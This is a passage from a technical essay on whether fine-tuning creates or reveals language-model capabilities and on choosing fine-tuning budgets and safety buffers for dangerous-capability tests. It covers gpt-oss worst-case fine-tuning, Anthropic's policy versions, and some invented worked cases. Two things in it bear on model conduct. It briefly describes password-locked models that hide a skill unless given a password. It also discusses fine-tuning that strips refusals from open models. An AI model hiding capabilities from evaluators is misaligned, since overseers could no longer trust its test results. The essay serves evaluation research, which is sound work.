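| Qwen3-1.7B, both operations and 300 combined examples | 75.1%, 98.8% | 89.3%, 100% |

Every model in the table could carry out each individual operation almost perfectly. They differed in whether they ever produced a complete solution that training could reward. The amount of reinforcement learning was about the same in every row, but the improvement in success rate on a single attempt ranged from 0 to 48 percentage points.

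Gemma is only an apparent exception. Reinforcement learning worked even though the model had solved none of the 150 test problems in 64 attempts each. According to its logs, however, before this training it could already solve 6 of the 2,000 training problems within 64 attempts, or roughly one success in 20,000 attempts. If the test problems were equally hard, there was about a 64% chance of seeing no success in the 9,600 test attempts. Someone who looked only at the test problems would miss the rare successes that training amplified and generalised, and would conclude that training had created the skill.

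A small improvement in the reliability of each step can also have a very large effect on longer tasks. If a model gets each step right 60% of the time, it completes a ten-step problem in 0.6% of attempts, frequently enough to earn rewards. It completes a forty-step problem about once in a billion attempts. If training on the short problems raises that 60% to 98%, the model completes the forty-step problems 45% of the time. By the sampling test, training created the ability to solve forty-step problems, although the model could already do every step.

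The results are weaker when a task needs a new idea. In *OMEGA* (2025), reinforcement learning improved separate mathematical skills, but the gains didn't reliably carry over to problems that combined them, and success on problems that needed a new strategy stayed near zero. *RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) found better transfer in programming, where models learned to write simulations they had rarely managed before and could combine what they had learned. It attributes the difference to programs being able to merge existing modules without new reasoning steps. But the models' success rate stayed near zero on simulations with qualitatively different behaviour.

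The skills that the training problems require also matter. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) found that training on tasks that combine skills also improved the individual skills, but training on the individual skills alone may not be enough for a model to combine them.

### Controlling the pretraining as well

In *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, Shen, Li and colleagues (2026) trained models only on chess so that they could control what the models saw in pretraining. The models had 5 million to 1 billion parameters. They learned first from records of human games, then from written-out lines of possible moves, and finally by reinforcement learning on puzzles. None of the puzzle positions in the test appeared in the training data.

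For the 20-million-parameter model, the best share of total compute to devote to reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as the budget grew. Ignoring the short supervised stage, reinforcement learning then used about 5% to 47% as much compute as pretraining. Success in one attempt kept rising with more reinforcement learning. Success within 16 attempts also rose for this small model, but it stayed nearly flat or fell slightly for the larger ones, and more pretraining often raised it more effectively.

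Because they used chess, Shen and colleagues could also measure the model's probability for every legal move. On easy puzzles, training mostly strengthened correct moves that the model already favoured. On hard puzzles, it sometimes raised a correct move from a probability below 5% into the model's top three, and sometimes strengthened a wrong move instead. They describe some of these correct moves as nearly absent beforehand. However, a move with a probability of 4% has a 48% chance of appearing in 16 attempts, so this category includes moves that the model could already produce in a modest number of attempts. The result still shows that reinforcement learning doesn't simply exaggerate all of a model's existing preferences. This is consistent with Li and Liu's formula, which allows a rare move to become more likely if it earns a higher reward.

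*On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) similarly controlled all the training stages for reasoning problems. Reinforcement learning could transfer a skill to a new context only if pretraining had included at least a little of that context. With the same total compute, mid-training followed by reinforcement learning did 10.8% better on the hardest unfamiliar problems than reinforcement learning alone.

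The order of the stages may matter too. Qu cites a 2026 study by Bansal and colleagues, who applied reinforcement learning directly to checkpoints from partway through pretraining and found that it could raise the success rate even when the model had many attempts at each problem. When they did supervised fine-tuning first, reinforcement learning mainly made the model more reliable on problems it could already solve.

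By late 2026, much of the dispute had shifted from whether reinforcement learning creates capabilities to when it does. Qu argues that the general question can't be answered without specifying what the base model can already do. The results show fairly consistently that training on final answers needs some successful attempts to start from. They are less consistent on how readily a model that has all the component skills will begin to combine them, and Gemma and Qwen3 had opposite results in the same experiment. Most of the controlled studies used models with fewer than 2 billion parameters, so it is unclear how far these findings apply to frontier models, whose developers now use far more reinforcement learning.

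### What came from outside the model

These results mean that a large compute ratio isn't enough to conclude that reinforcement learning created a capability, as ProRL illustrates. A small ratio doesn't rule that out either, because a checker that grades each step can get a model past a barrier with very little compute.

Knowing what the model had access to during training is more useful than knowing how much compute was used. When a program marks only final answers, reinforcement learning selects among the model's own attempts. Li and Liu suggest comparing this kind of training with supervised fine-tuning on similarly selected attempts, since ordinary demonstrations may not include the rare successes. If the results are similar, the selection explains the gain, and there is no need to credit reinforcement learning with a special power of discovery.

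Training can provide more information than that. A search procedure may save promising partial solutions that the model would normally abandon. A code interpreter returns error messages, a web search returns documents, and a stronger model acting as a grader may explain what went wrong. Each of these can supply far more than one bit per attempt. The developer may also order the problems by difficulty, so that successes in one round make the next round's problems reachable.

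The FLOP count barely reflects these differences. During an attempt, reading 2,000 tokens of search results takes about as much compute as writing 2,000 more tokens of reasoning, but only the search results can contain a fact that the model could not have learned or inferred from its earlier training.

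## Choosing a fine-tuning budget for tests of dangerous capability

An evaluator who wants to know whether a model could help someone build a weapon mainly needs to know how much compute, data, expertise and trial and error it would take to get that help by fine-tuning the model. This is true whether fine-tuning would reveal an ability the model already had or create a new one.

The evaluator still has to limit the fine-tuning compute. Without a limit, every model fails, because someone with enough compute and text can train any model into a different one. With a limit of zero, the test measures only how the released model behaves, which can be very misleading. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025) tested gpt-oss-120b, an OpenAI model whose weights anyone can download, on long questions about biological threats. It scored zero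 because it refused to answer. After further training, which also removed the refusals, it scored above the approximate expert baseline of 20%.

A claim that a model lacks a dangerous capability means that nobody could get the capability from that model with less than some amount of fine-tuning compute, so the evaluator has to state that amount.

### Three ways to set the budget

The simplest budget is a share of the training cost, such as the 1% in Anthropic's 2023 policy. An evaluator can work it out before testing, and an outsider can check it. But this budget rises with the developer's spending even though an attacker's funds don't. The table compares two models, assuming that fine-tuning runs on Nvidia H100 chips at 40% utilisation and $2 an hour.

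| | 8-billion-parameter model from earlier examples (7.2 × 10^23 FLOP) | Frontier model (10^26 FLOP) |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of 1% of the pretraining compute | about $10,000 | about $1.4 million |
| Share of pretraining compute that $1 million buys | about 100% | about 0.7% |

A 1% limit for the small model leaves out anyone who can spend more than $10,000. For the large model, the same limit covers a well-funded group and is far more than most individuals could pay. A fixed percentage is therefore most likely to be too low for small models, which are also the easiest to run and modify.

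Alternatively, the evaluator can describe a particular kind of attacker and give the testers the same resources. Wallace and colleagues assumed an attacker with technical expertise, strong infrastructure for reinforcement learning, the ability to collect specialised data, and a compute budget of, for example, seven figures in US dollars. They assumed the attacker could not train a comparable model from scratch.

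A seven-figure budget can be anywhere from $1 million to just under $10 million. At $2 an hour, the 2.664 million chip-hours that DeepSeek used to pretrain V3 would cost about $5.3 million. An attacker near the top of the range could therefore afford some pretraining runs, and would be held back mainly by a lack of expertise and data, which a budget for chips doesn't measure.

The attacker a test should assume also depends on the danger. Anthropic's current policy has one threshold for helping people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, make known kinds of chemical or biological weapons. Another threshold is for helping a well-resourced team, for example one with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs, make novel weapons. A fine-tuning budget that is realistic for the team would be unrealistic for the individual, so one test can't cover both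 thresholds.

A budget based on a share of compute or a described attacker reflects what someone could do on the day of the test. But people will use the model for months or years afterward, with techniques that don't exist yet. The evaluator can allow for this by forecasting which enhancements will appear before the next test and how much they will add. These forecasts are much harder to check than a budget, but leaving them out means assuming that techniques won't improve.

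These methods can be combined. A description of the attacker is the best guide to how much effort to put into the test, and a forecast then determines how far below the danger threshold the result needs to be. The compute share is still worth reporting because it lets readers compare tests.

### How Anthropic's triggers changed

Between 2023 and 2026, Anthropic moved from fixed numbers to case-by-case judgement.

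| Version of the policy | When to assess a model | Effort to draw out capabilities | Buffer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 (September 2023) | After every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Techniques costing less than 1% of total training cost | Sixfold |
| 2.0 (October 2024) | After a fourfold rise in effective compute, or six months of accumulated enhancements | What a realistic attacker could use | Informal forecasts |
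| 3.4 (July 2026) | In a report every three to six months, with extra analysis for significantly more capable models | No fixed amount | No fixed amount |

In the first version, Anthropic (2023) aimed to have its tests give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute it considered dangerous. A model that just avoided a warning could grow fourfold in effective compute before the next test and still be at only about two thirds of the dangerous level, which left a factor of 1.5 for anything else that might go wrong. The tests every three months were meant to catch improvements in fine-tuning and tools.

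In the second version, Anthropic measured these improvements in calendar time because it had no metric for how much they added. It extended the interval to six months because, according to its changelog, the three-month schedule had led teams to test often rather than thoroughly. Anthropic dropped the 1% figure because specific methods can become outdated as research advances. It dropped the sixfold buffer because the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set the size of a buffer with confidence.

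Anthropic had also struggled to apply the first version. According to a review of the first year in Anthropic (2026), a page that records changes to the policy, the tests in one domain were not designed to establish the sixfold buffer. Some tests left out basic techniques, such as having the model reason step by step or choosing the best of several answers. The latest round of tests finished three days late.

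The review rated the risk that it had substantially underestimated the models as low. A member of Anthropic's Alignment Stress-Testing team wrote in a comment on the forum post *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* that the tests had missed a significant part of what the models could do, but that the models were far enough from the thresholds that better testing was unlikely to have changed the result. That defence gets weaker as models approach the thresholds, which is when the choice of budget matters most.

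Anthropic rewrote the whole policy in February 2026, and it no longer ties assessments to a fixed rise in effective compute. Anthropic commits to publishing Risk Reports that describe its evidence, including evaluations, and its reasons for continuing to develop and release models. It must also analyse a newly released model separately if it judges the model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. The policy doesn't set an amount of fine-tuning for tests, so readers have to look for the amount used in the evidence for each model.

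### OpenAI's worst-case study

Before releasing gpt-oss in August 2025, OpenAI tried to find out how dangerous someone else could make it. Wallace and colleagues trained one version to be as capable as possible in biology and another in cybersecurity, using the reinforcement-learning system OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. They compared both versions with other open models and with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below its "High" risk level in both areas. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

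| Area | Effect of the extra training | Comparison with other models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | Substantial improvement on many tests | One point above o3 on one of four internal tests and below it on the others; similar to o3 on average in outside tests; generally the strongest open model |
| Cybersecurity | Slight improvement on professional-level challenges, within the margin of error | Below o3 on the challenges; no model succeeded in simulated networks without hints |

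OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the work and concluded that the model had not reached High in either area, according to the *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025). The finding contributed to the decision to release the weights.

The same fine-tuning budget can produce a large gain in one area and almost none in another, so a result from one area is weak evidence of what that budget would achieve elsewhere. Most of the gain in biology came from removing refusals and from web browsing. In cybersecurity, the original model never refused, and browsing rarely helped. Many of its failures came from weaknesses in general skills, such as managing time and sticking with a promising approach. OpenAI had already trained the model extensively on such skills, so a little more training on security problems added little.

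The budget also includes the number of attempts at each problem. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per problem to solve 75% of the professional-level security challenges. Someone working offline might be able to make that many attempts, but the number would probably deter anyone trying to avoid notice on a live system. An evaluator who fixes the fine-tuning compute but not the number of attempts leaves a large part of the attacker's resources undefined.

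The study may have underestimated the worst case. Wallace and colleagues describe their training data as relatively small and incomplete, and their tools as basic. More compute would not necessarily have helped without more data. They also relied mainly on reinforcement learning, which is a poor way to teach facts, and they acknowledge that further pretraining might have added knowledge that their method did not. However, gpt-oss did about as well in biology as o4-mini, even though OpenAI had roughly halved the amount of several biology datasets in gpt-oss's pretraining and made no such reduction for o4-mini. This suggests that restoring the missing text may not bring a quick gain, but the evidence is indirect because nobody tested restoring it.

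An evaluator can't tell from a single result whether the fine-tuning budget was large enough. Reporting scores at several budgets, such as $10,000, $100,000 and $1 million, would be more informative. If the score is still rising at the largest budget, the evaluator has measured what the model can do with that much fine-tuning but hasn't found its limit.

### Turning an expected gain into a safety buffer

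Davidson and colleagues recommend testing with the best enhancements available and then treating the measured capability as a lower bound, because later enhancements may raise it. A developer would leave a safety buffer between the capability level it considers dangerous and the lower level at which it introduces protective measures.

If the expected improvement is a compute-equivalent gain (CEG), the calculation is short. Let G be the factor by which the developer expects to increase effective compute through further pretraining before the next test, and E the CEG of the enhancements that will appear in the meantime. The buffer should be at least

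B = G × E

Suppose a developer has finished pretraining a model, so G is 1, and expects new enhancements to have a CEG of 5 before the next test. The developer should then act when the model reaches a fifth of the effective compute at which it would be dangerous. If the developer also planned to scale the model up fourfold, the buffer would have to be 20. Anthropic's sixfold buffer left room for a CEG of only 1.5 after a fourfold increase, but Davidson and colleagues estimate a CEG above 5 for most of the enhancements they surveyed.

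That comparison is a little unfair to Anthropic, because many of the surveyed gains are measured against models with no enhancement. An evaluator who has already used the best current techniques needs to forecast only the further gain from better ones. The improved verifier described earlier is a closer guide because its CEG of about 8 is measured against an ordinary verifier, but it is only one result on one mathematics benchmark.

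The developer then has to convert the buffer into a test score. Suppose the developer considers the model dangerous at a score of 60%, and each tenfold increase in pretraining compute adds s points. The buffer is then s × log₁₀(B) points. With no further pretraining, the developer should act at the following score.

| Expected CEG | If tenfold compute adds 10 points | If tenfold compute adds 20 points |
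|---|---|---|
| 2 | 57% | 54% |
| 5 | 53% | 46% |
| 20 | 47% | 34% |

All six combinations are plausible, and a model that scores 50% would be safe to release under three of them and not under the other three.

The more serious problem is that an enhancement's CEG can differ greatly between tasks and between model sizes, as with Toolformer. The developer uses the CEG because its evidence comes from other tasks, such as school mathematics. If it knew how many points the enhancement would add on the dangerous task, it could subtract those points directly and would not need the CEG.

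Some enhancements, such as connecting a model to laboratory equipment, have no meaningful compute-equivalent gain (CEG), so a buffer in effective compute does not protect against them. Evaluators have to anticipate these enhancements and include them in the test.

Davidson and colleagues suggest lowering the pass mark to build in a buffer without estimating a CEG. They cite Anthropic's 2023 policy, which counted a task as passed if the model succeeded 10% of the time, and treated the threshold as met if the model passed at least half of the tasks. This approach is easier to apply, and makes sense if later enhancements tend to turn occasional successes into reliable ones. But it gives no warning about tasks the model never completes, and nobody has established how large an enhancement a 10% pass mark would cover.

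A numerical buffer is still useful for exposing assumptions, though it is not a measured safety margin. In the example, a developer that acts at 53% is assuming that no enhancement with a CEG much above 5 will arrive before the next test, and others can dispute that assumption.

### Open weights and interfaces

A developer that offers a model only through an interface can monitor what people ask and what the model answers, and can later restrict risky features, limit how often people use them, or withdraw access. Davidson and colleagues argue that such monitoring may reduce the need for large buffers and exhaustive testing. The developer only has to forecast as far ahead as the next test, provided that it would notice a problem and act on it.

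A developer can't recall weights once it has published them, so it has only one chance to set the buffer for an open model. Suppose new enhancements have a compute-equivalent gain (CEG) of 2 every six months and their gains multiply. A developer that retests its closed model twice a year needs a buffer of 2. If people will still be using an open model in two years, its developer needs a buffer of 16. Diminishing returns would make the second figure smaller, but the open model would still need the larger buffer.

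The budget for an open model should also be larger because attackers can share the cost. If one group pays for an expensive fine-tune and publishes the result, everyone else can download it. Wallace and colleagues note that people have already published versions of many open models with the refusals removed. The budget should therefore reflect what the most capable person willing to publish could do, and that person may not intend any harm. Someone who improves a model for ordinary biology or security work may also make it more useful for attacks. Companies release open models partly so that customers can modify them. Amazon (2026), for instance, gave the ability to customise Ergo with one's own data as a reason for publishing its weights in December 2026.

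Developers that offer a model only through an interface still need a fine-tuning budget for their tests, because attackers may steal the weights and some developers sell fine-tuning as a service. Anthropic left headroom in its 2024 policy for both possibilities over the months after a test. It also warned that a model with dangerous capabilities might be unable to pass its safety tests if untrusted users could fine-tune it without moderation. For an evaluator, offering unmoderated fine-tuning is close to releasing the weights, except that the developer can still switch the service off.

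Developers of open models sometimes compare a new release with what people can already download. OpenAI gave this comparison more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases, and found that on most biology tests another open model already scored at or near the level of the released gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the other models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The release may therefore have added even less than the comparison suggests.

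But small additions can add up to a large one. If each new open model scores three points higher than the last on a dangerous task, ten releases raise the score by 30 points, although every developer could truthfully say that its own contribution was small. Wallace and colleagues warn about this and recommend also considering the absolute level of risk. Anthropic had guarded against the same problem in 2023 by measuring risk against a baseline that included search engines and textbooks but excluded other companies' language models.

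## Checks to run before calling a capability revealed

An evaluator can set a fine-tuning budget without knowing where a capability came from. Claiming that fine-tuning revealed the capability requires more evidence than a small compute ratio or a small dataset. *Continually self-improving AI*, for example, claims that fine-tuning revealed the reasoning ability of a model that matched the reasoning performance of OpenAI's o1-preview after training on only 1,000 samples.

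Five checks help to decide. Sampling the base model is cheap and sometimes settles the matter, so it makes sense to start there.

### 1. Sample the base model

Give the base model many attempts at each problem, and report pass@k together with k, the prompt and the sampling settings. One large batch is enough for every value of k. If c of n attempts at a problem are correct, the chance that k of them picked at random include a correct one is

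1 − choose(n − c, k) / choose(n, k)

where choose(a, b) is the number of ways to pick b items from a. With 4 correct answers in 1,000 attempts, this gives 0.4% for one attempt and 34% for a hundred.

If the base model succeeds clearly more often than guessing would, and its reasoning is sound, then fine-tuning revealed the capability, at least for that number of attempts. The dispute over whether reinforcement learning only reweights answers the base model could already produce depends on this measurement.

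Failure is weaker evidence than success. A model that fails 1,000 attempts at a problem probably has a success rate below 0.3%, but the rate could still be 0.1%. At that rate, a reinforcement learning run that samples a million answers would produce some correct ones and make them more frequent. If the fine-tuning used reinforcement learning, the judge should sample about as many answers from the original model as the training run did, and include the training problems.

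A low score may also be due to the prompt. *No Second Run* (2026), a report on training a 30-billion-parameter model from scratch, found that the same benchmark can give very different scores depending on whether the test includes worked examples and how it extracts the answer. On a set of programming problems, the best method changed during pretraining, so the developers took the highest score from all the methods. This is good practice, but the highest of several noisy scores tends to be too high, so it is safer to choose the method using half the problems and report the score on the other half.

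Even a wide search over prompts can miss a skill. The models that Greenblatt and colleagues locked with a password still had the skill, but someone without the password would probably have concluded that they lacked it.

### 2. Run the same fine-tuning from other starting points

To judge whether a base model learned a skill with little compute, we need to know how much a model without its pretraining would have needed. We can find out by running the same fine-tuning on a control, such as a network of the same design with random weights, an earlier checkpoint or a weaker model. We then compare how much compute the base model and the control each need to reach the same score.

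The idea goes back to *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, which measured the benefit of pretraining in units of data. Its OpenAI team asked how much more Python code a model with random weights would have needed to match a pretrained model of the same size. They called this amount the effective data transferred. When Python was scarce, it fitted

D_T = k × D_F^α × N^β

where D_F is the amount of fine-tuning data in characters and N is the number of parameters. For transfer from text to Python, k was 19,000, α was 0.18 and β was 0.38. In one example, a model with 40 million parameters was fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, and its pretraining was worth roughly 1,000 times that much extra Python. (The fitted formula gives a factor nearer 500.)

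The benefit of pretraining shrinks as fine-tuning data grows. By the formula, ten times as much Python data divides the multiplier by about 6.6. With very large Python datasets, small pretrained models did worse than models trained from random weights, and the team called this ossification. A comparison between pretrained models and models trained from random weights therefore holds only for a stated target score and amount of data.

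### The repaired ratio

In terms of compute, the comparison gives a better version of the compute ratio:

repaired ratio = C_base(s) / C_control(s)

C_base(s) is the least fine-tuning compute the base model needs to reach score s, and C_control(s) is the least the control needs. A ratio C_base(s)/C_control(s) of 0.01 means that the base model needed a hundredth of the control's compute. A ratio near 1 means that the pretraining only the base model had barely reduced the fine-tuning compute it needed.

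The main fault in the criterion "small compared with pretraining" is that pretraining compute mostly reflects learning other things. A better ratio compares fine-tuning compute with the compute needed to learn the skill without this pretraining. If a developer doubles the pretraining text by adding material irrelevant to the skill, the ratio of fine-tuning to pretraining compute halves, while the better ratio should stay about the same.

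Huang, Nickell and colleagues (2026) provide the numbers for such a comparison in *Curriculum Learning Teaches LLMs Long-Horizon Implicit Reasoning, Up To A Limit*. They trained models to pick the next step of a proof without writing out any reasoning. They measured difficulty by how many steps ahead a model has to search to choose correctly, and moved a model on to deeper problems once it got 98% right. The table shows the compute that Pythia-1.4B, an open model with 1.4 billion parameters, needed from several starting points. The last column gives the repaired ratio for the released model, using each of the other starting points as the control.

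| Starting point | Compute to reach 8 steps (10^18 FLOP) | Compute to reach 24 steps (10^18 FLOP) | Repaired ratio at 24 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Released model | 1.07 | 28.2 | |
| Checkpoint after 210 billion tokens | 1.04 | 27.7 | 1.02 |
| Checkpoint after 21 billion tokens | 3.79 | 203 | 0.14 |
| Checkpoint after 2.1 billion tokens | 9.95 | 259 | 0.11 |
| Random weights | 79.7 | 1,640 | 0.017 |

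The ordinary ratio depends heavily on how many steps ahead the model must look. Pretraining the 210-billion-token checkpoint took about 1.8 × 10^21 FLOP. Fine-tuning it to look 8 steps ahead took 0.06% as much compute, compared with 1.6% for 24 steps and 13% for 48. Someone using a 1% limit would say that fine-tuning revealed the ability to look 8 steps ahead but created the ability to look 24 ahead. The repaired ratio, which uses random weights as the baseline, only varies from 1.3% to 1.7%.

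Huang and colleagues found an even larger saving with Qwen3-0.6B, a smaller but more heavily pretrained model. It needed about 117 times less compute to reach 35 steps than when starting from random weights. They think this suggests that the training builds on capabilities already in the pretrained weights.

Those capabilities are not necessarily the skill itself. Much of the reduction in fine-tuning appeared very early in pretraining. The first 2.1 billion tokens alone cut the fine-tuning Pythia needed to reach 24 steps by a factor of six, and they are very unlikely to have taught it to search through proofs. *Universal pre-training by iterated random computation* (2025) pretrained a model on synthetic data produced by random computations, then trained it on real data. The model converged about a million training examples sooner than one with random weights, not counting roughly 20 million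 synthetic examples. Pretraining can evidently speed up later learning of a subject even when the pretraining data contains nothing about it.

### Choosing a control, and what can go wrong

A low repaired ratio against random weights is weak evidence of a latent skill, especially for a task in English, because the control has to learn English too. A high ratio is more informative, since the base model can't have had much of the skill if a network that starts from nothing learns it with almost as little compute. When the control is a late checkpoint, a high ratio is weak evidence that the skill was absent, because the control may already have had whatever the released model had. The ratio of 1.02 in the table shows only that the last part of pretraining added nothing useful for this task.

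The best control is a model pretrained the same way, with only the relevant subject removed from its data, like the filtered models in the medical and biological experiments. Few evaluators will have such a model, so they usually use an early checkpoint or a weaker model from the same family instead. Several things can bias that comparison.

- **Unfinished training.** *EvoLM* (2025) compared checkpoints taken after 20 and 40 billion tokens of a longer run with models whose whole training was planned for those amounts. The checkpoints did consistently worse. A checkpoint may therefore be a poorer learner than its token count suggests, which makes the repaired ratio too low.
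- **Training settings.** Random weights made little progress at the low learning rate that suited fine-tuning, so Huang and colleagues tuned that control separately. They didn't do so for the early checkpoints, which might have learned faster with other settings.
- **Misleading base scores.** In *No Second Run*, the base model's average score hardly changed between 8.1 and 11.5 trillion tokens of pretraining, but its score after the same short fine-tune rose from 70.5 to 72.9. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) likewise finds that the best performance attainable after post-training follows pretraining compute more consistently than base scores do. A weaker control should have had less pretraining, and not merely a lower score.

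The most obvious weakness is the amount of compute the control can require. If the repaired ratio is 0.01, the control needs 100 times as much compute as the run being judged. For a fine-tune that used 0.05% of pretraining compute, that is 5% of pretraining compute. The judge can stop sooner and report an upper bound. If the control still falls short after using ten times as much compute as the run being judged, the ratio is below 0.1.

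Some controls never reach the target. With random weights, Qwen3-0.6B got to 61 steps after 4.8 × 10^21 FLOP, while the pretrained version got to 244 with less than a third of that. One could extrapolate the control's learning curve. *No Second Run* fits scores to a straight line against the logarithm of the fine-tuning data, which gives the amount needed for a target score s* as

N* = N₀ × 10^((s* − b) / k)

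where b is the score after the first N₀ of data and k is the gain from each tenfold increase. But suppose a control scores 30% after 10 million tokens and the target is 70%. If it gains 10 points per tenfold increase, it needs 100 billion tokens. If it gains 8, it needs a trillion. The line may also flatten: Huang and colleagues estimate a ceiling of about 120 steps for the randomly initialised Qwen model, against 324 for the pretrained one.

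A control may also stall because of the training recipe, so one failed recipe doesn't show that the model can't learn the skill. When Huang and colleagues trained the pretrained Qwen model on problems of every depth up to 256 steps from the start, its accuracy stalled at about 45%. It reached 98% with the same compute when they increased the depth gradually.

Even a ratio near zero doesn't prove that the base model had the skill. Pretraining may have supplied a foundation that the control could never build, and fine-tuning may then have added the skill. There is also no established cutoff for calling a capability revealed. For medical knowledge that was known to be present but suppressed, Rathi and Radford's token counts give ratios from 0.08 to 0.67, depending on which filtered model serves as the control. Reporting the ratio and the control is therefore better than applying a cutoff.

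### 3. Find out what the training data added

The judge should list where the fine-tuning data came from and what help its producers had, including help from any stronger model. Orca's compute ratio, for example, leaves out its teacher models. If the data contain facts, the judge should test whether the base model can already state them. If the data contain solutions, the judge should check the probability the base model assigns to them. A low probability can reflect unfamiliar wording, so it helps to score only the answers, as Donoway and colleagues recommend.

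Retraining the model on altered data is more informative than reading the original data. The judge can fine-tune the base model again on the model's own successful attempts. If the gain is about the same, the teacher's knowledge wasn't necessary, though whoever picked out the successes still supplied some information. The judge can also fine-tune the base model on the original questions with the answers shuffled among them. Any improvement that remains probably comes from learning the format of the test.

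It is harder to establish what the pretraining data contained. *Scaling Laws for Transfer* tests whether stray Python in ordinary text could explain why larger models could already predict Python before fine-tuning. These models did about as well as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text, so the paper also tests models pretrained on text with that much Python deliberately mixed in. If stray code had been the whole explanation, this should have doubled the effective amount of Python. The effective amount rose 4.5-fold, and the paper concludes that most of the original ability came from ordinary text.

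*An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) estimates a related quantity, the transfer gap, by extending a fitted scaling law to unlimited pretraining. A large gap suggests that the fine-tuning data provides something that more pretraining of the same kind would not. The estimate depends on the fitted curve holding far outside the measured range.

New information in the fine-tuning data doesn't by itself show that fine-tuning created the capability. A stronger model's solutions may contain many facts the base model lacked, but the improvement may still come entirely from how the solutions are laid out.

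### 4. Test on problems unlike the training set

If the improvement disappears on new topics, longer problems or different wording, the model may have memorised answers or learned patterns specific to one test. In that case, fine-tuning neither revealed nor created the general capability.

The meaning of a broad improvement depends on whether the skill consists of facts or a procedure. If fine-tuning lets the model produce facts that the fine-tuning data neither contained nor implied, those facts must already have been stored in it, as with the suppressed biology knowledge that came back after training on unrelated Wikipedia articles.

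A learner can pick up a general procedure from a few examples, so success far beyond the training examples doesn't prove that a model already had the skill. *How Finite Brains Generalize Without Bound* (2026) trained machines on single tasks, such as reversing a string of symbols. Machines that had seen strings of at most five symbols learned the rule in training and could reverse a string of a million symbols without error. The test still has to go beyond the training range, because a model can fit its examples without learning the rule. In the same experiments, all 72 runs on short inputs fitted their examples, but 21 of them had examples too short to determine the rule, and none of those 21 worked on longer inputs.

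Real transfer results are usually less clear-cut. Huang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on synthetic proofs with made-up words, then tested it on 14 reasoning benchmarks in natural language. With equal compute, training on gradually deeper problems gave better results than training directly on the full range on 11 of the 14, and the largest difference was 14.3 points. Something general had changed, but the model could have either learned to search further ahead or become better at using deductive skills it already had. The behavioural distances proposed to the Joint Research Centre have the same limitation, since they measure how much a model's behaviour changed, not where the new behaviour came from.

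### 5. Look at the learning curve

Evaluators should test the model at many points during fine-tuning, starting after the first few examples. A steep rise followed by a plateau suggests that the examples showed the model which existing skill to use, while a score that keeps climbing as new examples arrive suggests that the model is learning the skill. Donoway and colleagues measure this difference with excess description length. This is the total, over all training answers, of how much worse the model predicted each answer when it first saw it than the finished model predicts new answers. *Bits That Count* reports that this total is orders of magnitude smaller for existing skills than for new ones.

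A variant of the test limits how many parameters training can change. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* found that training just 10 to 100 randomly chosen parameters could recover up to half of the improvement from full fine-tuning. So few parameters can't hold much new knowledge, although they might hold a simple rule.

Answer format is the most common source of confusion. A model may learn within a few updates to put its answer where the grader checks for it. Its score then rises steeply, even though it has gained no new skill and may not have had the capability before fine-tuning either. Plotting correct format and correct answers separately avoids this confusion.

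A sudden rise can also come late in training when a model is learning something new. If a task needs 100 separate pieces of knowledge and each example supplies one at random, it takes about 520 examples on average to see them all. On a test that requires every piece, the model would score almost zero until near the end. With very small datasets, the learning rate schedule can also affect the shape of the curve. Some runs in *Scaling Laws for Transfer* ended before the learning rate had finished its planned initial increase.

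### An invented case: 0.05% and created

Suppose a company takes the 8-billion-parameter model from earlier examples (7.2 × 10^23 FLOP of pretraining) and fine-tunes it to play a board game invented after the model's pretraining data was collected. Fine-tuning on 7.5 billion tokens of games in a compact notation takes 3.6 × 10^20 FLOP, or 0.05% of the pretraining compute, and the model's success rate on new puzzles reaches 70%. Judged only by the ratio of fine-tuning to pretraining compute, this would count as revealing a capability the model already had.

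A judge first gives the base model the rules, some worked examples and 1,000 attempts at each of 200 puzzles. Each solution takes three moves, with about 30 legal choices for each move, so random legal play has about a 1 in 27,000 chance of solving a puzzle on each attempt. Random play should therefore solve about 7 of the 200 puzzles at least once, and the base model solves 6.

The judge then trains two controls of the same size, trying three learning rates for each.

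| Starting point | Tokens to reach 70% | FLOP | Share of the base model's pretraining compute | Repaired ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 7.5 billion | 3.6 × 10^20 | 0.05% | |
| Checkpoint after 1% of pretraining | 9 billion | 4.3 × 10^20 | 0.06% | 0.83 |
| Random weights | 12 billion | 5.8 × 10^20 | 0.08% | 0.63 |

A network that learns the skill from scratch needs only 0.08% of the pretraining compute. Pretraining reduced that amount by a little over a third. If all six control runs are as long as the successful ones, they will use about 3 × 10^21 FLOP in total, more than eight times the compute of the run being judged. At the chip price and utilisation assumed in the previous section, they would cost a little over $4,000.

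The other checks also show that fine-tuning created this capability. The training games came from a search program that examined millions of positions. When they are replaced with games the base model played against itself, the success rate reaches only 5%. The original fine-tuned model solves 66% of puzzles taken from human tournaments and 38% on a wider board, so it has learned more than its training positions. After 20 million tokens of fine-tuning, its moves are almost always legal, but it solves only 1% of the puzzles. Its success rate then climbs to 14% after a billion tokens, 45% after 4 billion and 70% at the end.

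In the reverse case, also invented, a developer fine-tunes the same base model on its own checked solutions to accounting problems, repeating them until the model has processed 450 billion tokens, 3% of the pretraining total. Success on a single attempt rises from 8% to 90%, and under a 1% limit the skill would count as created. But the base model had solved 93% of the problems within 100 attempts, with sound working, and its single-attempt score reached 88% after only 50 million tokens of fine-tuning. The early checkpoint never gets near 88%, even with all 450 billion tokens, so the repaired ratio is at most about 0.0001. Fine-tuning therefore revealed the skill, and nearly all of the fine-tuning compute was unnecessary.

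### Verdicts

| What the checks find | Verdict |
|---|---|
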